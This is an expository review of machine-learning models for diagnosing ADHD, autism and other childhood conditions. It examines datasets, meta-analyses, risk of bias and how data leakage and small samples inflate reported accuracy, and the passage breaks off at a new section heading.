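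A University of Alberta team scored highest in the contest, with 124 of 195 points, without using any brain scans. Its logistic regression used data such as age, sex, handedness and IQ, and classified 62.5% of people correctly. Because the contest aimed to use brain scans, the organisers named a Johns Hopkins University team the winner, with 119 points. The Hopkins method correctly identified 94% of the typically developing children but only 21% of those with ADHD.

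Basic facts such as sex and IQ could predict ADHD because the groups differed in them. In the training data, 79% of the people with ADHD were male, compared with 53% of the others, and their average IQ was 106, compared with 114. A model trained on brain scans might therefore be detecting sex or IQ rather than ADHD.

Brown, Sidhu and colleagues (2012), in *ADHD-200 Global Competition*, the Alberta team's own account, compared the two kinds of data more carefully. They used 668 people from the training set, after leaving out 108 with scans of doubtful quality, and asked only whether each person had ADHD:

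| Data used | Best accuracy in cross-validation |
|---|---|
| None (always "no ADHD") | 64.2% |
| Resting-state scans | 70.7% |
| Personal data and site | 75.0% |

The scans contained some information, but less than a few personal facts, all of which are easy to collect except the IQ score. These facts included the site where each person was scanned, which the consortium's summary omits. Site explains little by itself, because guessing the more common group at each site would have been right for only about 65% of these people. It may have helped more in combination with sex and IQ.

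Brown and colleagues also trained models on only the brain areas that differed significantly between the groups. The best accuracy was 69.5%, no better than that of the other scan models. With hundreds of people, a small difference in averages can be statistically significant even when the two groups overlap almost completely, but such a difference is of little use for judging one child.

*Automated diagnoses of attention deficit hyperactive disorder using magnetic resonance imaging* reports that the winning team, from Johns Hopkins, tried hundreds of statistical approaches and found little diagnostic benefit in the images. Their models tended to fit noise because the signal was so weak and the data so plentiful. The fifth-placed team combined imaging and non-imaging data, according to *Network, Anatomical, and Non-Imaging Measures for the Prediction of ADHD Diagnosis*.

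Medication is another possible confounder in these scans. In Brown and colleagues' training data, 26% of the people with the combined type of ADHD had a recorded history of medication, compared with 2% of the comparison group, and medication data were missing for about a third of the whole sample. The consortium concluded that brain imaging could not yet diagnose ADHD and would probably never be a first-line test, partly because of its cost. It saw more promise in using scans for complicated cases or to guide treatment.

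#### The ABIDE autism scans

Autism researchers built a similar collection, the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE). Its first release, in 2012, contained data from 1,112 people, 539 of them autistic, at 17 sites. A second release later added data from about as many people. Like ADHD-200, it pooled scans that hospitals had already made for their own purposes, so scanners, instructions and participants varied from site to site.

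Small studies at single hospitals had reported high accuracy, but accuracy was lower on the larger ABIDE dataset. In 2013 Jared Nielsen and colleagues classified 964 people from ABIDE with 60% accuracy. Five years later Anibal Heinsfeld and colleagues reached 70% with a deep neural network. The autistic and control groups were almost equal in size, so guessing would have been right about half the time. The models had detected a real difference between the groups, but it was too small to use for diagnosis.

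Newer methods have not clearly changed this. The system that Ubaida and colleagues audited in 2026 had a balanced accuracy of only 0.637 without its questionnaire data.

#### Combining signals

Much recent work on ADHD combines several kinds of data in the hope that each will make up for the others' weaknesses. The simplest way is to join all of a child's features into one long row before training, and another is to train a separate model for each signal and combine their scores. *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (Walle and Bargshady, 2026) reviewed 25 studies that used combinations of brain scans, EEG, heart rate, eye movements, wearable sensors and behavioural tests. The studies had between 22 and 15,883 participants, and those that joined the features before training often reported accuracies above 80%.

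Walle and Bargshady did not pool the results because the data, devices and testing methods differed too much. They also could not get the full text of 79 of the 135 papers that looked relevant after the first screening, so the 25 studies in their review may not be typical of the field.

A model that combines signals also combines their confounders. A restless child moves in the scanner, blinks during the EEG and has a faster pulse, so the model can count the same restlessness three times. To show that a scan or sensor is worth its cost, researchers would need to compare the full model, on the same children, with one that uses only age, sex, IQ and a short questionnaire.

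## What the reviews report about accuracy and how reliable they are

Individual studies of these models report almost any accuracy from chance to perfect. Meta-analyses pool these results, and their estimates for autism are high, at about 91% sensitivity and 87% specificity in the largest recent analysis that counts each study once. For ADHD, the one available pooled estimate covers only EEG. There seems to be no pooled estimate for conduct problems, or for anxiety and depression in young people.

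### How reviewers combine studies

Averaging sensitivity and specificity separately across studies ignores the link between them. In the invented study, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 raised sensitivity from 80% to 92.5% and cut specificity from 90% to 75%. If two hospitals used that model, one at each threshold, a reviewer who looked only at sensitivity would think the hospital using 0.3 had the better model.

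A bivariate random-effects model treats the two measures as a pair. "Random-effects" means that each study has its own true sensitivity and specificity, scattered around an overall average. Wang and colleagues used a common version, the Reitsma model, which works roughly like this:

1. Convert each study's sensitivity and specificity to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. In the invented study, 80% becomes ln(32/8) = 1.39 and 90% becomes ln(54/6) = 2.20.
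2. Calculate how much chance could have moved each value. For sensitivity, the variance is 1/32 + 1/8 = 0.16, and a larger study would have a smaller one.
3. Fit a two-dimensional bell curve to the studies' true values. This takes five numbers: the two averages, the variance between studies for each measure (τ²), and the correlation between the measures.
4. Convert the two averages back to percentages.

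The fitted model also produces a summary ROC curve, which shows the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity across studies. Researchers also call the area under this curve an AUC, but it describes a set of studies. So a summary AUC of 0.94 does not mean that a typical model ranks an autistic child above a non-autistic child 94% of the time.

Reviewers usually describe heterogeneity with I²:

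I² = 100% × (Q − df) / Q

Q is the sum of the studies' squared distances from their average, each divided by that study's sampling variance, and df is the number of studies minus one. If 26 studies differed only by chance, Q would be about 25. Wang and colleagues' I² for sensitivity was 96.7%, which corresponds to a Q of about 760.

With that much variation, an average can differ from the result of every study. If half the studies in a review had a sensitivity of 98% and the other half 70%, the pooled figure would be about 91%. A clinic would need to know which half it resembled, and it could not learn that from the average.

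Heterogeneity also changes how much each study counts. The model weights a study by roughly 1 / (*s*² + τ²), where *s*² is the variance due to chance. The invented study has 40 autistic children, while the study of Israeli well-baby records by Ben-Sasson and colleagues has 1,164. On sampling error alone, the Israeli study would get 34 times as much weight for sensitivity as the invented one. With the τ² of 1.05 that Wang and colleagues found, it gets only about 14% more. A meta-analysis of very different studies therefore comes close to a simple average, regardless of the studies' sizes.

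I² is easy to misread because it rises with the size of the studies, even when the differences between them are small, and because it depends on the formula used. *Applications of machine learning algorithms to detect digital addiction*, a meta-analysis on a related topic, reports an I² of 99.5% for accuracy but 20.9% for sensitivity and specificity under a bivariate calculation.

The variance between studies (τ²) is more useful because it can be converted into a range of expected accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, τ² was 1.05 for sensitivity and 0.30 for specificity. If the variation between studies follows a normal distribution, about 95% of similar studies would have a true sensitivity between 57% and 99% and a true specificity between 69% and 95%. These ranges are wide enough that a new model could be excellent or nearly useless.

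### Twenty-six autism studies

Wang and colleagues searched five databases up to 30 September 2025. They read 102 papers in full and excluded 76, most often because they were off topic (28) or lacked the figures for a 2 × 2 table (22). They also excluded studies based mainly on MRI because they wanted methods cheap enough for wide use. They acknowledge that they had not planned this when they registered the review. Excluding these studies could have raised or lowered the average, since small MRI studies often report very high accuracy, while the best-known models trained on the large ABIDE collection reached only 60% to 70%.

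The remaining 26 studies all concern autism but otherwise have little in common. Their inputs include ADOS score sheets, handwriting, retinal photographs, health records, and skin conductance measured in virtual reality. Seventeen contributed fewer than 100 people to the analysis. The smallest contributed 12, six of them autistic, so one missed case would lower its sensitivity by 17 percentage points. The largest contributed 775,941. The share of participants with autism ranged from 0.15% to 97.8%.

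The reviewers took one result from each study. When a paper tested several models, they used the one its authors had named as the main model. Three of these papers named no main model, so the reviewers used the best performer. The table gives the main result and three checks on it, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Studies included | Number | Sensitivity | Specificity | Summary AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
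| All | 26 | 90.8% (86.1–94.0) | 86.8% (83.0–89.8) | 0.936 |
| One per overlapping dataset | 21 | 87.0% (82.0–90.8) | 84.1% (81.3–86.5) | 0.900 |
| Without the three "best performer" results | 23 | 90.1% (84.8–93.7) | 82.9% (81.4–84.4) | 0.867 |
| Clearly defined reference standard only | 16 | 91.0% (85.2–94.6) | 90.3% (85.4–93.7) | 0.957 |

The second row shows the effect of adjusting for people who may appear in more than one study. Three studies used the same ADOS archives, two used the SPARK project, and three drew on the same or probably overlapping children in Shenzhen. Keeping one study from each cluster lowered sensitivity by less than four points, but it raised the share of autistic people whom the models missed by about two-fifths, from 9.2% to 13.0%.

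Double counting mainly makes the confidence interval too narrow; it does not in itself raise an average. The average fell here because the five discarded studies, as a group, had better results than the rest. One was a SPARK study by Thapa and colleagues, and removing only that study would have lowered sensitivity to 89.4%.

#### One study's effect on specificity

Nearly all of the fall in specificity in the third row of the table, from 86.8% to 82.9%, comes from one paper, so it is weak evidence that picking the best model inflates results. Wang and colleagues also repeated the analysis 26 times, omitting a different study each time. Without the 2015 paper by Kosmicki and colleagues, specificity was 83.0% and the confidence interval shrank to 81.5–84.4%, so this paper probably accounted for much of the variation in specificity.

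That paper's 12-item model had a specificity of 97% against the ADOS formula but only 71% against clinicians' diagnoses. The meta-analysis uses the group sizes from the comparison with the formula (1,924 autistic people out of 2,138). The paper with the most influence on pooled specificity therefore seems to have contributed a figure for how well the model reproduces the formula it was trained to reproduce. About 83% is probably a better guide to specificity in these studies than 87%.

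The same problem affects the last row, where performance improved when the reviewers kept only studies with a clearly defined reference standard. They take this as a sign that vague diagnoses did not drive the main result. However, they class the reference standard in the Kosmicki paper as clear and the one in the 2014 study by Duda and colleagues, which contributed a comparison with clinicians' diagnoses, as unclear. The restriction also removes the three largest studies and the tablet study by Perochon and colleagues. Of the 16 remaining studies, 12 have fewer than 100 participants. The higher figures may be due more to small, tidy samples than to better diagnosis.

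The pooled sensitivity and specificity correspond to a diagnostic odds ratio of about 65, or 35 after removing overlapping datasets. Sun, McEwan and colleagues reviewed a narrower set of studies on social behaviour and found a ratio of 15.9 after allowing for shared participants.

### Do some methods work better?

Wang and colleagues also pooled the studies in subgroups of four or more:

| Subgroup | Studies | Sensitivity | Specificity |
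|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adolescents | 21 | 91.1% | 87.5% |
| Adults or mixed ages | 4 | 95.3% | 85.8% |
| Cross-validation | 15 | 88.8% | 88.4% |
| Held-out part of the same data | 5 | 87.8% | 88.6% |
| External validation | 5 | 94.0% | 85.6% |
| Clinical or behavioural data | 9 | 93.4% | 88.9% |
| Eye tracking, video or audio | 5 | 91.0% | 87.8% |
| EEG | 4 | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Several kinds of data combined | 7 | 83.5% | 80.7% |
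| Support vector machines | 8 | 92.2% | 90.9% |
| Ensembles other than random forests | 6 | 85.7% | 82.0% |

The table is not a safe basis for using EEG, avoiding combined data or preferring support vector machines to boosted trees, even though its figures favour all three. The four EEG studies have 222 participants between them. The studies with combined data include the tablet study, whose comparison group included toddlers with a developmental or language delay. This makes classification harder than in a study that compares 20 autistic children with 20 healthy volunteers.

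The reviewers used meta-regression to test whether these characteristics could explain the differences between studies. This method adds a characteristic, such as age group, to the bivariate model and checks whether the fit improves by more than expected by chance. Age group made no clear difference (P = 0.88), nor did the kind of data (P = 0.74) or the validation method (P = 0.18). However, only five studies used external validation, and the interval for their specificity was wide (71% to 93%), so the reviewers could not have determined whether the validation method matters.

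Only the broad class of algorithm was statistically significant at the 5% level (P = 0.03). Ensembles had the lowest sensitivity (83.8%) and specificity (82.0%). Traditional single models had a sensitivity of 93.0% and a specificity of 86.9%, and the three deep networks 89.8% and 92.0%. But when the reviewers compared the classes in pairs, they found no statistically significant differences.

Differences between the samples could also explain this result. Four of the six ensemble studies in the table had more than 400 participants, including the Israeli health records study and both SPARK studies, while seven of the eight support vector machine studies had fewer than 100. Researchers tend to use boosted trees on large, messy datasets, which produce lower reported accuracy. Separating the algorithm's effect from the sample's would require running both methods on data from the same people.

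### Risk of bias in the autism studies

Two reviewers rated each study separately with the modified QUADAS-AI checklist, after which Wang and colleagues arrived at these totals:

| Part of the study | High risk | Unclear | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient selection | 23 | 0 | 3 |
| The AI test | 18 | 0 | 8 |
| Reference standard | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Flow and timing | 0 | 17 | 9 |

Patient selection is the most serious weakness. Most researchers recruited whoever was convenient, or recruited one group with a firm autism diagnosis and another with typical development. Both methods leave out children whose diagnosis clinicians are unsure about. For the same reason, the reviewers had high concern that the participants in 21 of the 26 studies did not match the people who would use such a tool. The high-risk ratings for the AI test mainly reflect a lack of independent evaluation. The unclear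 ratings for timing arose because most papers did not report how long after the diagnosis the child took the AI test.

Pooling studies cannot correct flaws that most of them share. If 23 of 26 samples are probably too easy, combining them gives a more precise estimate of performance on easy samples.

Reviewers also look for signs that disappointing results went unpublished. Small studies with poor results are easier to abandon than large ones, so if many are missing, the small studies that remain will look better than the large ones. Deeks' test, which checks for this pattern, showed nothing clear in the full set of 26 studies (P = 0.50), but among the 21 without overlapping data, smaller studies had markedly higher odds ratios (P < 0.001). Among the 16 with clear reference standards, smaller studies tended to have lower odds ratios, but the trend was not significant.

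Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent evidence of missing studies, which fairly summarises four tests with conflicting results. But the test assumes that studies are independent, and the set of 21 comes closest to meeting that assumption, so its result deserves more attention than the others. Small studies can also show better results for reasons other than selective publication, such as easier samples.

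### Other reviews of autism

A second meta-analysis gives even higher figures. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-based models for autism spectrum disorder*, published in December 2025 with a focus on Arab populations, reports a sensitivity of 91.8%, a specificity of 90.7% and a diagnostic odds ratio of 109. It required clinician-confirmed diagnoses, which is a strength, but its figures come from 59 model evaluations in only ten studies.

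Results from several models tested on the same children are not independent. If the analysis treated them as separate studies, the confidence interval for sensitivity, 89.0% to 94.2%, is too narrow, and papers that tested many models counted for more than papers that tested one. The review of social behaviour mentioned above shows how much this can matter, because its odds ratio for the same seven studies ranged from 6.2 to 59 under different rules. The total of 26,569 "instances" also may not be a count of people.

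In studies of Arab participants alone, sensitivity was higher (94.2%) and specificity lower (87.6%). The paper links this to culture and language and recommends adapting the tools. With so few studies, different thresholds would explain the pattern equally well.

Onyango, Wanjiku and Oketch (2026), in *Machine Learning Models for Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection*, searched two databases up to 29 July 2026 and found 237 eligible reports. They did not calculate an average because they judged that the populations, data and validation methods differed too much. Their review is limited because they did not register it in advance, assessed many reports from titles and abstracts, and examined only 20 studies in detail, chosen because enough information was available. Their decision not to pool the results therefore rested partly on their lack of the full papers.

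The reviews describe two recent studies with results well below the pooled averages. An analysis of home videos of 510 children aged 18 to 48 months had an AUC of 0.83 and an accuracy of 75%. A test of how toddlers respond to their names had an AUC of 0.81 and an accuracy of 74.8%. Two studies are weak evidence, but both used short recordings of young children, and quick, cheap tests like these could reach many families.

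The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues pooled the results but warned against treating the average as the performance to expect in clinics. Pooling was useful mainly because it showed how much the results vary and how far one paper could change the average.

### ADHD

The review *Diagnosis of ADHD in Children with EEG and Machine Learning* (Quintero López, Gil Vera and Ruiz Quintero, 2025) does pool the results of 26 EEG studies, and its estimates are extremely high: 98% accuracy, 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity.

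Several features of the review would push those numbers up. It excluded studies with an accuracy below 65%. This rule removed only one study, but a review that excludes studies for their poor results can no longer estimate how well the method works. The reviewers also excluded four studies of children who had ADHD along with other conditions or genetic syndromes, and they considered only open-access papers. Of the 30 studies they kept for the wider review, 28 compared children who had ADHD with healthy children. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 135, although the reviewers cite advice that a validation study needs at least 100 cases.

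The three pooled figures are also odd as a set, because within any single study accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity and must lie between them. A pooled accuracy of 98% alongside 95% and 96% for the other two is possible only because each figure has its own weights. The reviewers weighted studies by the inverse of their variance. If they did this with raw percentages, near-perfect studies would have dominated. In a study of 100 children, the variance of an accuracy of 80% is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, while for 99% it is about 0.0001, so a study reporting 99% would get 16 times the weight of one the same size reporting 80%. Using log-odds avoids this particular distortion. The abstract also gives 94.92% as the highest accuracy the models achieved, which is lower than the pooled average.

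Other reviews give simple averages. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for children with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, covered 52 studies, 20 of which used brain imaging. Ameri and colleagues covered 42 studies. The largest review, *Can neuroimaging-based machine learning deliver reliable ADHD classification?*, covered 236 studies that used EEG or MRI. The table shows these averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets where reported.

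| Review | Studies | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintero López and colleagues (pooled, EEG) | 26 | 98% | 95% | 96% |
| Sun, Cai and colleagues | 52 | 83.1% (53.2–98.2) | 74.7% (33.0–98.2) | 84.1% (58.8–99.1) |
| Ameri and colleagues | 42 | 87.7% (67.0–99.6) | 87.1% (50.0–99.7) | 85.0% (65.0–99.7) |
| *Can neuroimaging-based machine learning deliver reliable ADHD classification?* | 236 | 87% | not given | not given |

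These averages are less precise than they look. Not every study reported every measure, so each column is based on a different subset of studies. In the review by Sun, Cai and colleagues, 45 studies reported accuracy and 35 reported sensitivity. The average sensitivity of about 75% means that a typical model missed about one in four children with ADHD, which is not apparent from the accuracy of 83%. Only five of the 42 studies that Ameri and colleagues reviewed gave confidence intervals, so there is no good way to judge how much of the spread in results is due to chance.

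A simple average gives a study of 24 people the same weight as one of 238,696, and the review by Ameri and colleagues includes studies of both sizes. The largest study, by Garcia-Argibay and colleagues, had a best accuracy of 69.0%, close to the bottom of the range of accuracies.

In the collection of 236 studies, smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy than larger ones. Walle and Bargshady describe the same pattern in psychiatric brain imaging generally, where small studies have reported accuracies up to 95% and large studies of the same diagnostic question have reported about 60% to 65%. Of the 25 studies they reviewed, only six dealt exclusively with children, while 14 dealt exclusively with adults.

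Accuracy in the 236 studies has also risen substantially over the years. Better algorithms may explain some of the rise. But many studies used validation methods that make overfitting more likely, and very few included children with other clinical conditions, so the rise is weak evidence that the models have become more useful. Accuracy was higher in EEG studies than in MRI studies, and higher when participants performed a cognitive task during the recording than when they did not.

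Reviewers also disagree about the quality of this work. Ameri and colleagues rated all 42 of their studies as having a low risk of bias, although seven had not reported how they validated their models. They used checklists from the Joanna Briggs Institute, an Australian organisation for evidence-based health care. Walle and Bargshady, by contrast, cite a review of ADHD prediction models in which 67% had a high risk of bias and only 7% had undergone external validation. The second assessment is easier to believe, because the Joanna Briggs checklists cover general study design, such as sampling and confounding, and a study can do well on them while testing its model badly.

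*Deep learning for diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD)* (2026), a meta-analysis of studies using brain images and signals, may provide a broader estimate. It was presented at a conference in Hong Kong in June 2026 but remains unpublished. For now, there seems to be no pooled sensitivity and specificity for ADHD models across all kinds of data.

### Conduct problems, anxiety and depression

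There appears to be no pooled estimate of accuracy for conduct disorder or oppositional defiant disorder, and the individual studies would be hard to combine. In *Machine learning prediction of conduct problems in children*, Berluti, Amormino and colleagues (2025) followed 3,517 children from age nine or ten and predicted which would have either disorder one, two and three years later. A random forest did best of the four methods they tried.

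Çağır, Kurban and Özmen (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Classification of Conduct Disorder Comorbidity in Youth With ADHD*, tried to identify the 38 adolescents who also had conduct disorder in a group of 138 with ADHD. This task is closer to a real clinical problem, but the researchers started with 99 variables, more than two for every case of conduct disorder.

Averaging the results of these two studies would be meaningless because one forecasts a disorder in a broad group of children and the other identifies an existing disorder in a clinic. Berluti and colleagues used data from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, as did Lena Chan and colleagues in their study of conduct disorder, so pooling their results would probably count many of the same children twice.

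There also seems to be no pooled accuracy estimate for anxiety or depression in children and adolescents. The closest reviews are by Khare and colleagues, who looked only at body and brain signals, and Cao and colleagues, who reviewed social media studies that were not specific to young people. Figures from adults would be a poor substitute, since depression can look different in children.

### The umbrella review

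Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez searched for systematic reviews on neurodevelopmental disorders in children under 12, published from January 2015 to August 2025. They included 64 of the 148 records they found. Conduct problems, anxiety and depression were outside their scope.

Accuracy in these reviews ranged from 66%, for models based on head, face and eye movements, to 99%, for some models based on brain images, voice or motion sensors. The autism reviews usually reported more than 90% for brain scans and EEG, and the ADHD reviews that gave figures reported 80% to 92%. The autism figure is hard to reconcile with the results from ABIDE. The most likely explanation is that the reviews included many small studies with near-perfect scores, as happened with ADHD.

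Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez used AMSTAR-2 to rate the quality of the 64 reviews. They rated 51 (80%) as critically low, nine as low, one as moderate and three (5%) as high. The review by Khare and colleagues is among the 51. The four reviews rated moderate or high all dealt with autism, ADHD or both, in some cases along with other disorders.

Four faults account for most of the poor ratings:

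| Fault | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Did not take the studies' risk of bias into account when interpreting the results | 82.8% |
| Did not register a protocol in advance | 81.3% |
| Did not give reasons for excluding studies | 73.4% |
| Did not assess risk of bias in a satisfactory way | 65.6% |

All four items are critical, and two critical faults are enough for the lowest rating. The reviews did somewhat better on literature searches, but only 7.8% searched comprehensively. Another 54.7% earned only partial credit because they skipped sources such as trial registries. The items on statistical pooling did not apply to more than 87% of the reviews, so at most eight of the 64 combined their studies' results in a meta-analysis. Most of the accuracy figures in this literature are therefore ranges or simple averages.

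Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez caution that a low rating reflects how closely a review followed certain reporting standards, not its scientific value. They also point out that reporting standards for AI diagnosis are still developing. A review without a registered protocol cannot be rated above low, however good the rest is.

This defence is reasonable for some of the faults, since a team can forget to register a protocol and still do careful work. It is less convincing for the two items about bias. A review that reports 95% accuracy without assessing how the researchers chose the children, or whether they tested the model on new people, omits what readers most need to know. About two-thirds of the reviews did not assess bias properly, and more than four-fifths did not account for it in their conclusions.

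Thirty-two of the reviews pointed to a lack of external validation, 31 to a need for standard ways of collecting data and building models, and 26 to small or unvaried samples. Seventeen warned of bias or overfitting. Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez call the gap between excellent technical results and little practical effect a "performance paradox", though the gap would be less surprising if the technical results are too high.

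### Retracted photographs and older models

The studies based on the Kaggle face photographs do not affect the main autism estimate, because none of the 26 studies that Wang and colleagues included used those photographs. The only one they classed as imaging used photographs of the retina. They also excluded studies that counted images instead of people, which would have made it hard for a Kaggle study to qualify, since nobody knows which child is in which picture. The meta-analysis focused on Arab populations required a clinician's diagnosis, which the Kaggle photographs also lack.

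The umbrella review is more likely to be affected by the retracted papers. A few of its 64 reviews covered facial images, and its search ended in August 2025, three months before Springer Nature began its retractions, so reviewers working before then would have had no notice from the publisher. The umbrella review's tables list the reviews but not the original studies behind them, so a reader would have to check each review's references to find out whether any of the retracted papers contributed to the accuracy figures.

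Nearly all of this evidence also concerns models built before 2026. Of the 26 autism studies, 12 appeared in 2020 or earlier, and the newest is from 2025. Most used support vector machines, decision trees or ensembles, and none used a general-purpose chat model. The search behind the pooled EEG estimate for ADHD ended in July 2024. In the umbrella review, transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were still less common than older methods. A newer model might do better or worse than these averages, and only a test on new children would show which.

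## How a study can overstate its own accuracy

Researchers can easily overstate a model's accuracy without meaning to if they test few children, report only the model that scored highest by chance among many, or let information about the test children reach the model (data leakage). Other researchers have measured how much this inflates accuracy by training models on pure noise and by re-analysing real recordings.

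### Too few children

If a model would classify 70% of children correctly in the long run, its measured accuracy in a test of 40 children has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40) = 0.072. About 95% of such results fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 14 points, of the true value, so one team might report 56% and another 84% for the same model. Sensitivity is even less certain. If 20 of the 40 children have the disorder and the true sensitivity is 70%, the margin is 20 points either way.

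Chance lowers results as often as it raises them, but researchers and journals are more likely to publish the high ones. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, about one in nine tests on 40 children would show an accuracy of 80% or more. If only those results were published, every published figure would be at least ten points too high. With 400 children, a result that high would almost never happen.

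In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of inflated accuracy in 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people. The median study had 80 participants. Studies with larger samples tended to report lower accuracy (the correlation with the logarithm of sample size was −0.70), and sample size accounted for about half of the variation in accuracy.

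This is the opposite of what should happen, because models usually learn better from more examples. When Vabalas and colleagues simulated two groups with a real difference between them and tested the models properly, accuracy rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% with around 700 people. Easier samples in the small studies may explain part of the pattern, along with faulty testing and selective publication.

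A larger test group would narrow the margin of error. For this model, a margin of five percentage points would require about 320 children. Researchers who cannot recruit that many can at least report a confidence interval.

### Picking the best of many models

Researchers often try several algorithms, each with many settings, and report the one that did best. Suppose they try 20 models that guess at random and independently. With 40 children, half of whom have the disorder, each model's accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. The best of 20 such results is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the reported accuracy would average about 65% (50 + 1.87 × 7.9).

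| Children tested | Margin for a model with 70% accuracy | Expected best of 20 guessing models |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±14 points | 65% |
| 100 | ±9 points | 59% |
| 400 | ±4.5 points | 55% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 53% |

Real models trained on the same children tend to make similar mistakes, so the best of 20 is less likely to score well by luck than the best of 20 independent guessers. But an automated search can try thousands of combinations. When Vabalas and colleagues trained support vector machines on pure noise, the apparent accuracy rose with the number of settings they tried. The apparent accuracy of logistic regression did not, probably because changing its settings alters the model much less.

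The brain-scan system that Ubaida and colleagues audited had this fault too. Its developers saved the network at many stages of training and kept the version that did best on the hospital they used for testing. Without that choice, the same network put almost everybody in one group. Ubaida and colleagues also replaced scores that the system had generated from the diagnoses. The two corrections lowered balanced accuracy from 0.637 to 0.557, close to chance. They then used a simpler model, added some personal data and closed the remaining leaks, which raised balanced accuracy to 0.632.

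Researchers normally compare several models, but a study can overstate its accuracy if it reports the best model's score from the same test used to choose it. In a review of AI in mental health research, Tornero-Costa and colleagues (2023) found that researchers had developed about a fifth of the models by comparing several methods without first assessing which were suitable. Researchers can avoid this bias by naming one main model and threshold in advance, or by testing the chosen model once on children whose data were not used in the comparison.

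### Selecting features on all the data

Data leakage is harder to notice because the researchers may appear to have kept the training and test children apart. In one common form, they choose the most promising features before dividing the data.

A study can overstate its accuracy if the children used to test a feature also helped to choose it. For example, a team might have data on 40 children, half of them with ADHD, and 1,000 meaningless yes-or-no features decided by coin tosses. By luck, the best feature will match the diagnosis in about 30 children. If the team picks that feature and then runs cross-validation, it will find an accuracy of about 75%. If the team sets ten children aside first and picks the best feature using the other 30, that feature will match the diagnosis in about five of the ten.

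Real datasets offer luck far more chances. The ADHD studies in the review by Sun, Cai and colleagues used up to 13,585,634 features.

Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured the effect on real brain scans from four large datasets. They used the most promising 5% of functional connections to predict attention problems, reasoning-test scores and age. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual values in one dataset of several hundred young people.

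| What the model predicted | Features chosen from training data only | Features chosen from all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The scans contained almost no usable information about attention problems, but leakage alone made them look moderately informative. It added little to the prediction of age, which was already strong. Leakage therefore inflates accuracy most where the real signal is weak, as it seems to be in brain scans of children with ADHD. The leaky models also gave weight to different brain connections, so a study with leakage may misidentify which parts of the brain matter as well as overstate its accuracy.

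Some other forms of data leakage did little to inflate the results. Correcting for scanner differences on all the data at once changed the correlations by at most 0.01, and putting siblings in both the training and test sets raised them by at most 0.02. Adjusting all the data together for background characteristics made the predictions worse. Ubaida and colleagues found that the scanner correction raised AUC in their autism data, but only by 0.02 to 0.03 and only in some models.

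Vabalas and colleagues used simulations with noise to separate the effect of choosing features from that of tuning a model's settings. Choosing features on all the data pushed accuracy above 50% at every sample size from 20 to 1,000, even when they tuned the settings correctly. Tuning on all the data, with features chosen correctly, inflated accuracy much less. The simulated studies cut 50 features to ten, so tuning could matter more in a study that keeps all its features.

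### The same child in training and test data

*Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* (Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues, 2024) reports that many studies randomly assign segments of brain recordings to the training and test sets. Segments from most people then appear in both sets, so the model can score well by recognising those people, as with the filmed children in the invented study.

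Two teams measured the effect in the same public dataset, which contains EEG recordings of 61 children with ADHD and 60 without, made while the children counted cartoon characters. Geethapriya and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, cut the recordings into 4,173 segments of four seconds. They tested each model twice, first splitting the segments at random and then keeping all of a child's segments together:

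| Model | Accuracy, segments split at random | Accuracy, split by child |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 90.0% | 65.6% |
| Random forest | 86.3% | 65.1% |
| Logistic regression | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Convolutional network | 75.2% | 72.7% |
| Recurrent network | 65.3% | 61.6% |
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 72.5% | 65.7% |

Always answering "ADHD" would have been right for 56% of the segments. The first three models used the strength of the brain rhythms at each electrode. Skull thickness and electrode contact affect these measurements and stay much the same throughout a session, so the measurements can help identify the person. The neural networks used the raw signal and lost less accuracy.

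Geethapriya and Pattabiraman conclude from weak evidence that convolutional networks generalise better to new children. The convolutional network's AUC was 0.72, the same as the support vector machine's. Its accuracy was higher largely because it labelled more segments as ADHD, including 47% of those from children without ADHD.

In *Window leakage in clinical EEG machine learning*, Aggul (2026) used two-second segments that overlapped by half, so neighbouring segments shared one second of signal. The balanced accuracy of a random forest fell from 95.6% to 61.0% when Aggul split the data by child. In recordings of 149 adults, 100 of them with Parkinson's disease, it fell from 92.0% to 56.2%. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to ADHD or to one set of recordings.

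In Aggul's analysis, the best network had a balanced accuracy of 73.4% when tested on new children, with a 95% confidence interval from 65.6% to 80.4%. The width of the interval depended mainly on the number of children, which was 121, so having 15,014 segments did little to reduce the uncertainty.

A reader can sometimes use arithmetic to spot results based on segments. De Giacomo, Palmieri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning and deep learning applied to EEG and fNIRS*, reviewed 27 autism studies that used EEG or near-infrared light, which measures blood oxygen near the brain's surface. One study of 16 children used 70% of its data for training and 30% for testing, and reported 99% accuracy. Thirty per cent of 16 children is about five, and a model tested on five children can be 80% or 100% accurate but not 99%. The researchers must have counted parts of each child's data instead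 of whole children, or averaged many repeated tests. Neither would prove leakage, but if they counted parts, a reader would need to know how they split the segments between training and testing.

### Copying children before the split

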